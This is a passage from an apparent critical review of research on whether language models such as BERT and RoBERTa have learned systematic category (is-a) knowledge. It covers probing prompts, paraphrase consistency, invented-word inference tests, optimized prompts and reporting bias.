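The closed list keeps adjectives out of the results, and adjectives can't change the order of the nouns just by taking most of the probability. But if writers rarely put a category noun after "cars are", training has given BERT little reason to get the order of those nouns right, and the ranking may depend on which nouns are common in general. The published examples fit this explanation. In five of the six plural prompts, BERT's first choice was "fish", "trees" or "flowers", and only one of the five was correct. Dividing each noun's probability by its probability in a neutral prompt, "___ are ___", would test the explanation, but Ravichander and colleagues don't report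 doing so.

Their third kind of prompt also supports the objection. They took 186 sentences from Wikipedia that mention a category member, such as an awl in a description of surgery, and masked the member's name. BERT ranked the right category first for 73.7% of them, compared with 31.7% for always choosing the largest category. This shows that BERT can choose sensibly among the nine nouns when the sentence needs a noun, but it isn't evidence of what BERT has learned about awls, because the name "awl" is hidden.

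The singular prompts were also easier than they should have been, because the article "an" gave away the answer "insect". BERT ranked "insect" first for both bumblebees and bedbugs. In the plural prompts, which have no article, its top answers were "birds" for one and "fish" for the other.

The prompt's wording therefore explains much of the 23-point drop, but not all of it. A person who had to pick one of nine nouns to complete "cars are" would pick "vehicles" even if the sentence seemed odd. "Cars and other ___" would be a fairer test, because it needs a plural noun and has no article to hint at the answer. If BERT still preferred "trees" there, grammar could not explain the choice.

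### What BERT answered instead

Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 of BERT's errors with the open vocabulary. In 14% of them, the answer was a valid hypernym that wasn't one of the nine categories. If that share holds for all the errors, counting these answers as correct would raise BERT's success rate from 23.1% to about 34%. Another 10% of the 50 errors repeated the subject, as in "A yacht is a yacht".

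In 30% of these cases, BERT gave a generic word, often a part of speech, such as "An imaret is a noun", which describes the word rather than the thing. In 12%, it gave a fragment of the subject, such as "A penknife is a pen". Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT learned this from true sentences like "a steamboat is a boat". But English compounds usually name their category at the end, so the pattern should give "A penknife is a knife". BERT seems to have copied part of the word without following that rule.

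They couldn't explain the remaining 34%. They note that BERT often defaulted to "horse" or "dog" in this group, but the percentages they give amount to only three "horse" answers and two "dog" answers.

They also found that the words BERT categorized correctly occur on average 5,098 times in Wikipedia, compared with 4,360 for the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it hardly justifies their description of BERT as particularly vulnerable to rare words. A stronger result is that BERT was right for 78.3% of the pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the exact form "x is a y". They therefore suggest that BERT may be acting as "a sophisticated n-gram index", meaning a store of word sequences it has read.

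The comparison doesn't establish that the sentence itself helped BERT, because pairs that appear in this form are probably more familiar in other ways too. A model that only looked up memorized sentences would also fail on the other pairs. If the 78.3% refers to the singular test with nine candidates, as seems likely, and half of the pairs occurred in that form, BERT must have been right for at least about 57% of the rest. If fewer than half did, that minimum is higher. Memorized sentences may well have helped BERT, but something else, possibly association, contributed more to its score.

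### Categories the classifier had not seen

A competence should extend to new items as well as new wordings. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues used BERT's internal vectors instead of its completions. They trained a probing classifier, a small network that receives the vectors for two words and predicts whether the second is a hypernym of the first. The wrong pairs were hard to reject, such as "skyscraper" with "vehicle", because vehicles are man-made objects, as buildings are. Half of the pairs were right, so guessing would score 50%.

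With BERT's vectors, the classifier was right 92.8% of the time when the hypernyms had appeared in training and only the members were new, but 58.5% of the time when both were new. Static vectors such as Word2Vec's scored 58.2% in the second condition, so BERT's vectors lost almost all their advantage. Based on this result, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models (2026)* warns that such classifiers can inflate scores.

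A classifier can easily get the high score without learning the is-a relation. It can learn separately to recognize birds, vehicles and so on, and then check whether the second word matches. Such a classifier couldn't handle a category that was not in its training data. But to recognize birds among words it wasn't trained on, it would still need BERT's vectors to contain a good deal of information about which words are birds.

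The low score is harder to interpret because the data had only nine categories, and the classifier had to infer a general relation from the few it saw in training. A person who knew nothing about the task might also conclude that it was about those particular categories. The low score is good evidence that this classifier didn't find a general is-a relation, but weaker evidence that BERT's vectors don't contain one.

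### The same fact in different words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested many more wordings than singular and plural. Its dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" express the same relation. The relations mostly concern particular people, places and products, so the results are only indirect evidence about categories. The patterns are still useful here because experts wrote or corrected them, and graduate students who checked a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the sentences meant the same.

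For each relation with one correct answer, the models chose from a list of possible answers. With n wordings of a fact, consistency is

C = (pairs of wordings with the same answer) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C can be lower than the share of wordings that agree. If four out of five wordings get the same answer, only 6 of the 10 pairs match, so C is 60%. A second score counts a fact as correct only if every wording gets the right answer.

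| | Correct with one wording | Consistency | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| Larger BERT | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Both sizes of RoBERTa do worse on the strictest measure than a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. Elazar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that BERT does better because Wikipedia makes up most of its training text and only a small part of RoBERTa's.

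Some of the inconsistency arises because the models never learned the fact in question, so their answers are guesses that vary with the wording. The larger BERT, for example, attributed iCloud to Microsoft, Google and Sony in turn. Such errors are little evidence of how a model uses the facts it has learned, so Elazar and colleagues also measured consistency on only the facts that at least one wording had elicited. The larger RoBERTa's consistency was 60.5% on these facts and 46.8% on the others, so missing knowledge accounts for part of the inconsistency, but most of it remains.

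The larger RoBERTa gave different answers about 20% of the time even when two patterns had the same main words and grammatical structure and differed only in something like tense or word order. This inconsistency is hard to attribute to the prompt.

Models trained on more text are generally more consistent. A RoBERTa-style model trained on a billion tokens was consistent 50.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for one trained on 100 million. The exception was a smaller model trained on only a million tokens, which was consistent 37.1% of the time although it was right only 11.2% of the time. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability? (2024)* trained models from the same series further on a reasoning task and found that accuracy and consistency both rose steadily with the amount of original training text.

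Elazar and colleagues also tried to make the smaller BERT more consistent with extra training that penalized it for predicting different answers to different wordings. Training on three relations raised its consistency on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right with every wording from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they left out the usual masked-word training during this stage, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, because BERT often gave the same wrong answer to different wordings.

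### Drawing conclusions about invented things

Someone who knows that people are animals can conclude that a newly introduced person is an animal. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of inference in BERT and RoBERTa. Ontological knowledge here means knowledge of classes and properties rather than facts about individuals.

They first checked what the models had stored about 783 classes from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. When naming a broader class, the smaller lower-case BERT scored 15.1% on first answers with handwritten prompts and 37.9% with prompts that included trained vectors in place of words. Always guessing frequent answers scored 8.1%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the larger version of the same BERT scored 11.6% and 31.0%.

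The inference prompts had this form, where X stands for an invented name:

X is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, X is a particular ___.

Wu and colleagues represented X with an artificial vector close to the mask token's instead of a name, so the model could have no memory of X. They tested six rules. Two concern categories directly: a member of a class belongs to any broader class, and the broader-class relation is transitive. Lin and Ng's *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?* (2022) examines transitivity on its own. Wu and colleagues' other four rules concern properties, for example that anyone who plays for a sports team must be a person.

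Each premise could be explicit (stated in the prompt), implicit (missing from the prompt but apparently stored in the model), or absent from both. Stating "Person is an animal" raised the rank of the right answer considerably. But that sentence contains the word "animal", and words already in a prompt become more likely in the gap, so Wu and colleagues doubt that the improvement shows reasoning. Stating "X is a person" often made results worse. It adds the word "person", which then competes with "animal". Since X is a person, "person" is also a true answer, so this failure shows a flaw only in the prompt and its answer key.

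The implicit condition is the most interesting because the answer isn't in the prompt. Models did better when they had stored the premise than when they hadn't, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models can use implicit knowledge to some extent. But the researchers ranked the premises by how well the model had completed them earlier and counted the top half as stored. This weakens their conclusion, because a model that tends to answer "animal" in any sentence of this kind will correctly complete both "Person is an ___" and the sentence about X without inferring anything.

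A test with one of the property rules gives clearer evidence of failure. When the premise stated a property in different words from the answer, the smaller BERT's scores were between 23% and 49% lower than on a rule where the wording matched. This drop would be expected if the model were copying words from the premise rather than inferring the answer, but other differences between the two rules could also have contributed.

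The 2023 version of ChatGPT did better. When both premises were stated, it chose the right answer out of 20 options 97.1% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the smaller BERT. When the premise about classes was missing, ChatGPT was right 82.8% of the time if it had correctly answered a question about that premise, and 13.5% of the time if it had not answered that question correctly.

### Wugs and daxes

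Adding a second invented creature makes copying much less useful. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) did this in *COMPS* while testing property inheritance, the inference that a robin can do what birds can, or that a new kind of robin can do what robins can. They compared 22 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and left-to-right models such as GPT-2.

The simplest test uses 49,280 pairs of sentences, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and checks whether a model rates the property as more probable in the first. The models did well when the second sentence was about something unrelated, such as a bottle for "can breathe", but none got more than 76% right when it was about something similar. This suggests that much of the models' knowledge of properties is coarse.

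For animals, Misra and colleagues then added the invented words:

| Test | Sentences | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known animal | A robin can fly / A penguin can fly | 67.1% |
| New member | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly / the same with "penguin" | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly / a dax can fly | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | The same sentences, but with the wug introduced before the dax | 47.2% |

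Guessing would give 50% accuracy throughout. The models did as well with wugs as with robins, so they weren't just recalling the phrase "a robin can fly". But the prompt about wugs still contains "robin" and not "penguin", so an association between "robin" and "fly" is enough to produce the right answer.

With the dax present, the prompt mentions both animals, and the model has to keep track of which creature is which. Accuracy then depended on the order of the sentences. A model that ignored the animals and always gave the property to the creature mentioned last would score 100% with the distraction first and 0% with it in between, an average of 50%. The 22 models averaged 53.2% over the two orders, so as a group they barely used the information about which creature was the robin.

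The left-to-right models came closest to following that simple rule, and the larger ones followed it more closely. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fell to about 24% accuracy with the distraction in between, and the largest GPT-3 also scored below chance on a small sample. The masked models lost about as much accuracy overall but showed no consistent preference for the last creature, probably because they read in both directions.

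Misra and colleagues also worry about "spurious" successes. In 41.3% of the cases where a model had wrongly preferred the penguin, it got the sentence about the wug right. Random choices would give 50%, which makes the figure less alarming. Together with the averages in the table, the 41.3% figure implies that models were right about the wug in roughly 82% of the cases where they had been right about the robin. The models' answers about new members therefore mostly followed their answers about old ones, as long as nothing else interfered.

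The choice of invented words seems to matter little. "Wug" is the name of a birdlike creature in a language test for children, but new nonsense words produced the same preferences 80% of the time. Misra and colleagues didn't test people and say it is an open question how well people resist this kind of distraction. But three short sentences are not much to keep track of, and the right answer follows from the first two and a fact about penguins.

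### Larger and newer models

Larger models answer paraphrased prompts more consistently, but the improvement with size is slow. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, ran a corrected version of ParaRel on four sizes of LLaMA, a left-to-right model. Consistency was 60% for the larger BERT, 67% for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and 71% for LLaMA with 65 billion. Each doubling in size added about one percentage point. The smaller version of Atlas, which looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering, reached 74% with 330 million parameters.

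Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same trend in newer models. *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* tested six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on reworded questions. The larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less. Step-by-step reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but even the reasoning models changed many answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs (2025)*, accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of .79). Among the smaller models, the less capable ones tended to be more consistent, although they were often wrong.

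An apparent gap in knowledge can still be a matter of phrasing in much larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing? (2026)* scored each answer to a set of science questions in several wordings instead of one. This reduced the gap between English and Spanish accuracy from 4.4 to 1.9 points for a 72-billion-parameter model, and from 4.0 to 2.7 points for a 120-billion-parameter one. None of the models in these studies is among the leading ones of late 2026, so the results show a trend but not where it stands now.

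*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of testing what Gemma-2-2B, a small left-to-right model, has learned about categories. One measured the probability of "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of", and the other measured the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. Over a large set of true and false pairs, the two scores had a correlation of .76. Much of that came from the easy contrast between true and false pairs. The correlation was .55 within the true pairs and .45 within the false ones.

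In the first of their two examples of disagreement, Gemma answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a low probability as a completion. These answers are consistent, because people usually say that a poodle is a kind of dog, and a completion can be true without being likely. In the second, Gemma's top completion for "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. These answers do conflict, though the botanical and culinary senses of "fruit" may explain why.

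Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model to rank its yes-or-no answers in the same order as its completions. The correlation between the two rose to .94, but the model's score for separating true pairs from false ones fell slightly, from 97.0 to 93.5 out of 100. As with Elazar and colleagues' most consistent BERT, the answers became more consistent but not more accurate. Results for part-of relations also differ between methods. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs (2025)* found that models sometimes failed to recognize parts they had just listed, and did better when the researchers measured sentence probabilities directly.

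An experiment with invented categories provides the best evidence that word prediction can produce something like systematic category knowledge. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities and arranged them in a small hierarchy. They mixed sentences about the entities into the ordinary training text of left-to-right models, where these sentences made up 2% to 4% of the tokens. None of the sentences stated the hierarchy, which was reflected only in the properties the entities shared. The two members of each lowest-level category had the most properties in common.

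One entity also had a property P that its partner E never appeared with. To see whether the models extended P to E, Sobotka and colleagues compared it with control properties C_i, which belonged to entities in other categories:

advantage = log p(P | E) − average of log p(C_i | E)

The advantage was positive, so the models extended a new property more readily within a category than outside it. When the entities shared no properties, the difference disappeared. The models couldn't have copied the answer, because every word was invented and no sentence linked P to E. The result meets the main requirement for evidence of systematic knowledge, though on a tiny scale. It shows that the probabilities shifted, but not necessarily that the correct answer ranked first.

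The effect was stronger in models with more earlier training and weaker in larger models given the same amount of text. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorize each fact so quickly that they have less need to group the entities, and they found that larger models did memorize faster. They tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters. The effect also faded after the sentences about the hierarchy stopped appearing in training.

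### When the prompt is at fault

Hagström and colleagues found that flaws in ParaRel affected every model's consistency. Some patterns were unidiomatic, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Some lists contained overlapping answers, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" for a place of birth. If a model answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another, the score counts the answers as inconsistent even though they don't contradict each other.

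Category prompts can also have several correct answers, since a robin is a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. If "A robin is a ___" produces "bird" and "A robin is a type of ___" produces "animal", both answers are correct, so the change shows a problem with the scoring rather than the model. The low rank of "mammal" for poodles is another example of this problem, as is much of the difficulty with the prompt "robins are".

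A failure counts against systematic knowledge when both prompts are natural, only one answer is right and the model has shown that it can produce that answer. The changes in RoBERTa's answers when tense or word order varies come close to meeting these conditions for facts about individuals. For categories, the clearest case is the test with the wug and the dax. The sentences are plain English, and swapping their order doesn't change which creature is a robin. Missing facts about robins can't explain the errors. Misra and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the items where a model had already preferred "A robin can fly" to "A penguin can fly", and the distraction still caused a large drop in accuracy.

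## What training data and prompts contribute to the completions

When BERT completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird", it may be reproducing a sentence from its training text or generalizing from other sentences about robins. The word "robin" may also have had little effect, because "bird" may be a fairly likely word after "is a" whatever the subject. That last possibility is the easiest to check, by hiding the subject and seeing what BERT predicts.

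### Hiding the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, did this with LAMA, the collection of facts that Kassner and Schütze used for their negated prompts. LAMA comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which compared the facts that language models store with databases extracted from text. Cao, Lin and colleagues used the part that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth. Two of these relations, "instance of" and "subclass of", concern categories.

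A model can do fairly well on LAMA by guessing common answers. For the average relation, the most common answer is correct for 22.0% of the facts. The larger BERT got 30.4% right, only 8 points more than a program that always gives that answer. So Cao, Lin and colleagues built a second collection, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. BERT's score fell to 16.5%, but its range of answers barely changed. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52% of its completions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the facts.

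They then hid the subject, as in "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's probabilities for the second gap with its answers to the full WIKI-UNI prompts. The correlation was above .6 in more than half of the relations. They call this "guided guessing", meaning that the wording makes certain answers likely and the subject moderately influences the choice.

A correlation like this isn't always a fault. In a model whose predictions are consistent with each other,

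P(bird | A ___ is a ___) = Σ_x P(x | A ___ is a ___) · P(bird | A x is a ___)

where x runs over every possible subject. The prediction without a subject is the average of the predictions with one, weighted by how likely each subject is. Even a model that knew every category would therefore show a high correlation on a natural sample of subjects. WIKI-UNI is not a natural sample, though. A model that knew the facts in it would spread its answers evenly, so here the correlation does show a bias towards what the prompt makes likely.

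The same data show that the subject named in the prompt affects BERT's answers more than "guided guessing" suggests. Always giving the same answer would score 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored about ten times that. BERT's lead over constant guessing was 15 points on WIKI-UNI and 8 on LAMA. Cao, Lin and colleagues are right that BERT is not a reliable source of facts, but these results don't show that it ignores the subject.

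Their most useful finding for category prompts is that irrelevant wording can change accuracy. For "instance of", BERT got 30.2% right with "x is a ___" and 52.6% with "x is a small ___", although being small has nothing to do with belonging to a category. Adding "small" moved BERT's predictions without a subject closer to the mix of answers in LAMA. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, fell from 23.0 to 14.0. Similarly, BERT was much better at identifying where people worked with "x was born in ___" than with "x used to work in ___". When one category prompt beats another, it may have brought out more knowledge, or it may just have moved the predictions closer to the dataset's mix of answers.

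Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Putting ten solved cases before the question raised BERT's score from 30.4% to 36.2%. But when Cao, Lin and colleagues ranked the right answer only against words of the same type, such as other cities, the examples raised its rank in 33% of cases and lowered it in 31%. The examples helped BERT produce the right type of word but did almost nothing to help it choose the right answer within that type.

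### Prompts found by optimization

A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, so a score from a single prompt looks like a lower bound on what the model has learned. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave this as their reason to search for better prompts in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. By mining text and paraphrasing, they raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%.

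Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up on readable sentences. Their prompts have the form

[subject] T₁ T₂ … T_m ___

where each T can be any token in the vocabulary. All the Ts start as mask tokens. The program runs the prompt on facts with known answers and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to one T's vector would raise the log probability of the right answers fastest. It then gives every token w in the vocabulary a score:

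score(w) = e_w · ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

Here e_w is the token's stored vector and ∇ is the gradient. A high score means that swapping in w will probably help. The score is only an approximation, so the program tests the highest-scoring candidates in the real model, keeps the one that works best and repeats.

Shin and colleagues' search for prompts reached 43.3% on LAMA, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. Because the search doesn't change BERT's weights, they treat the result as a measure of knowledge the model already had. The prompts it finds are gibberish. The one for musical instruments has "playingdrum concertoative electric" between the subject and the gap.

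Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took the idea a step further with a method called OptiPrompt. They saw no reason why each T had to be a real token, so they let it be any vector and adjusted the vectors directly to minimize

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | prompt with s)

where D is the set of training facts for a relation, and each fact has a subject s and an answer o. Starting from the vectors of a handwritten prompt, OptiPrompt got 48.6% of LAMA right.

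### The same search on a network that has read nothing

The lower-bound argument works only if all the information comes from BERT, but these searches also use up to 1,000 training facts per relation. None of the training facts is in LAMA, but they have patterns that can help predict the answers to facts that are. For example, 72% of the answers for "continent" are Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues found that a simple classifier with no language model, which only counted which words in a subject's name go with which answers, got 24.6% of LAMA right. It had learned, among other things, that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

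To see whether learned prompts do the same, they ran the searches on a copy of BERT's network with random weights. It has seen no text at all, so any correct answers must come from the facts used to train the prompt. They used a slightly smaller set of facts for this comparison:

| | Smaller BERT | Same network, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 30.6% | not run |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
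| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |

A network that has not been trained on any text can complete a fifth of the facts correctly if the prompt has been trained enough. Most of these correct completions came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer every time.

AutoPrompt scored zero on a random network, probably because its search fails there, but on the real BERT it also found prompts that elicit the same answer regardless of subject. For the relation "position held", it produced a string including "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", which led BERT to answer "bishop" for every subject.

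It would be wrong to subtract 19.9 from 50.8 and call the rest knowledge, since BERT might get many of the guessable facts right without guessing. Zhong and colleagues instead split LAMA in two. A fact is easy if the word-counting classifier or one of two retrained networks with randomized weights gets it right, and hard otherwise. These are the results for the two category relations:

| | Handwritten | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
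|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass of, easy (374 facts) | 32.9% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Subclass of, hard (590 facts) | 29.3% | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| Instance of, easy (316 facts) | 48.1% | 79.7% | 94.0% |
| Instance of, hard (606 facts) | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.7% |

OptiPrompt's largest gains are on the easy facts, but it also gains 18 or 19 points on the hard ones. Crediting all of that gain on the hard facts to BERT seems too generous. One of the "subclass of" facts is that an edible mushroom is a mushroom. A prompt that makes BERT repeat the last word of the subject gets such items right, including those with words that the controls never saw and therefore got wrong. It is unclear how many of the hard facts are like this.

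A score from a learned prompt is a lower bound on what a model has learned only if the researcher also runs the prompt search on an untrained network. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' trained prompts for naming broader classes. Even readable prompts can carry information about the answers if researchers choose them by score. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" made BERT answer "bishop" for 50.9% of the subjects instead of 9.5%, when "bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3%.

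A single handwritten prompt can miss some of what a model has learned. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models with many wordings of each fact and found that they hold more knowledge than even the best single template reveals.

### What RoBERTa learns early and late

Anything in a completion that the prompt doesn't supply must come from training, and it is hard to tell from a finished model how it was learned. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained the smaller RoBERTa on 205 GB of text, saved about 62 versions during training, and ran the same tests on each.

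The model learned grammar first. On tests that extract parts of speech and similar information from the model's vectors, 97% of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. Facts and common sense took longer, and on most of those tests the model needed more than half of the training to reach 97% of its best score. Some scores fluctuated or fell.

Performance on several of the oLMpics reasoning tasks hardly improved during training. RoBERTa stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects, though the larger RoBERTa did much better in Talmor and colleagues' tests, so model size may explain the failure. On sentences like "A chicken ___ has horns", with choices from "never" to "always", the model did best before training started. It showed the most promising signs of learning when naming a category that includes both a ferry and a floatplane, although even the fully trained larger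 RoBERTa was not far above chance on this task.

These percentages measure progress towards each test's own peak, so a test can be "97% learned" with a poor score. They also don't show when RoBERTa learned that robins are birds. Scores leveled off quickly on the part of LAMA that contains "instance of" and "subclass of", but those are only two of the 41 relations in that part.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on 12 GB each of Wikipedia, news and stories. The choice of text affected factual knowledge most. The model trained on stories did worst on facts and, more surprisingly, on most of the common-sense tests too. Going from 4 GB of Wikipedia to 12 GB made little difference, but a 36 GB mixture of all three sources improved every kind of knowledge. The researchers suggest that variety matters more than quantity. That's plausible, but the mixture was also three times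 as large as each single-source set, so a 12 GB mixture would have been a better comparison.

### Rules learned from artificial facts

When a model is trained on real text, nobody can be sure whether it inferred a fact or read it. Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT did better on pairs that appear together in Wikipedia, but this is only a correlation. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) aims to replace such correlations with causal estimates. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) avoided uncertainty about what the model had read by writing the training data themselves.

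They trained BERT from scratch on facts made of arbitrary codes for things, relations and attributes, with a separate set of facts for each of six logical rules. BERT saw the premises and 90% of the conclusions. The test was whether it could complete the other 10%. The examples here are English equivalents:

| Rule | Example | Correct on unseen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
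| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

Implication is one of the two rules that matter most for categories, since it lets a model infer that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. BERT scored 80.5% on this rule. However, each category in the data came with four properties, and BERT had usually seen the other three for the item in question. It could have inferred that a dog has hair from the dog's other mammal properties and ignored the statement "a dog is a mammal". That is still a useful generalization, but it relies on shared properties and may not need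 the category.

Composition means combining "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal" to get "a robin is an animal", and BERT failed at it completely. Kassner and colleagues then sorted the items into groups of ten, gave all members of a group the same relations to members of other groups, and added facts about which items belonged together. Accuracy rose to as much as 76%. They take this to mean that BERT can learn two-step rules if the data have enough structure. I think a simpler explanation fits. If nine members of a group are faster than snails, the tenth probably is too, and BERT could predict this without a chain of reasoning.

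The near-perfect score for symmetry was misleading, because BERT also reversed non-symmetric relations in close to 100% of cases. Even after Kassner and colleagues added relations with plenty of evidence against symmetry, BERT treated only 14.9% of the unseen facts for those relations as one-way. A model that made this error with categories would go from "a robin is a bird" to "a bird is a robin." Real text has far more evidence about direction than these small data sets, so BERT may make the error less often when trained on real text.

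The same study also tested memorization, using a much smaller BERT that couldn't store everything. The model learned almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times in training, and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times. In a second experiment, facts that fitted a pattern shared by a group, like "sparrows can fly", were easier to learn than exceptions, like "penguins can dive". When each fact appeared once, the model completed all the regular facts correctly and about 80% of the exceptions. When the exceptions appeared ten times each, it completed all of them correctly but only about 90% of the regular facts. The two kinds of fact seem to compete for the model's limited capacity.

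Kassner and colleagues infer that a model doesn't need to store "pigeons can fly" if it has seen enough other flying birds, because it can work out the missing fact from them. They could have tested this with their data, since they randomly left about half of the regular facts out of training. But they tested the model only on facts it had trained on.

### Categories that nobody names

Sobotka and colleagues did test the missing facts, in the experiment with eight invented entities described earlier. The entities are the endpoints of a tree that splits in two at each of three levels. Each branching point has two properties, which all the entities below it share. So the two entities in a lowest-level pair share six properties, entities one level further apart share four, and the most distant ones share two. The models could learn about the tree only from sentences like "bisder gruffles deakly",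 in 30 different phrasings.

The models were Pythia and OLMo 2, which predict text from left to right. In the main runs, Sobotka and colleagues continued the ordinary training of partly trained versions for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 text sequences in each batch were about the invented entities.

One entity, bisder, also had an extra property P, "chubbles bragely". Its partner, ruper, never appeared with that property in training. Each of the six entities outside the pair had its own extra property, such as "chubbles rourly", which serves as a control. The verb is always the same, so the test is whether "bragely" is more probable than controls such as "rourly" after "ruper chubbles". The advantage, as before, is the log probability of P for ruper minus the average for the six controls. The experimenters averaged it over 12 sentence frames, ten of which did not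 appear in training. An advantage of zero means that P is about as probable as a typical control, and an advantage of 0.69 means that it is about twice as probable.

The probabilities of all the properties rose during training because the models were learning the new words. The probabilities then separated, with facts the models had read highest, the partner's property next and the controls lowest. This order held for the rest of the 5,000 steps. The later fading took only a few hundred steps, and the models lost the facts as well.

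Earlier training also affected later learning. When the experimenters regrouped the same entities into a conflicting tree, the models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had started fresh. Larger versions that had learned the groups, but none of the extra properties, extended a new property to the right partner after seeing it in a few example sentences in the prompt. If the examples implied a different grouping from the one learned in training, the models eventually followed the examples.

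It's debatable whether this is category knowledge. Bisder and ruper appear in nearly identical sentences, so a model that gives them similar vectors will make similar predictions for both, with no category involved. But people's categories may partly work this way too, and psychologists have proposed accounts of human induction that rely only on shared features. The experiment can't distinguish predictions based on a category from predictions based on similar vectors.

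Sobotka and colleagues tested no masked models, so it is uncertain whether their result applies to BERT. Both kinds of training push models to give similar vectors to words with similar contexts, and BERT's success with grouped facts in the experiments of Kassner and colleagues also suggests that the result applies. BERT and RoBERTa are also about the size of the smaller Pythia models, in which the effect was strongest. But the invented names are two or three tokens long, so a model trained with one token masked at a time could often predict that token from the rest of the name, and would learn less about the properties. The tree is also tiny and perfectly regular, and it appeared in every training batch. When it appeared less often, the models failed to learn even the facts they were trained on.

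### What writers leave out

Real text omits some facts partly because of reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. Writers have more reason to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow.

Most of the research on this concerns properties, above all color. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' color predictions match biased text more closely than they match what people perceive, and that models do worst on objects with a single typical color. On average, the models exaggerated the bias in the text by 5% to 6%. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models are better than text mining at estimating how plausible ordinary but unmentioned things are, but that they overestimate how plausible very rare things are.

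Larger models seem to be less affected by reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies had repeatedly found that models like RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplify the bias, but that much larger models such as PaLM overcame some forms of it. The bias can affect people too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about animals' colors reflect the poor information in what sighted people say.

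In is-a completions, reporting bias affects some levels of the hierarchy more than others. Encyclopedia writers have good reason to say that a robin is a bird, but little reason to add that it is an animal. A low probability for "animal" is therefore weak evidence that BERT hasn't learned that a robin is an animal. A correct completion with "animal" is more informative than one with "bird", because BERT is less likely to have copied it from its training text.

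Dividing a completion's probability by its probability in a neutral prompt can correct for "animal" being a rare completion in general, but not for writers' tendency to avoid the word for robins while using it freely for creatures that readers may not recognize.

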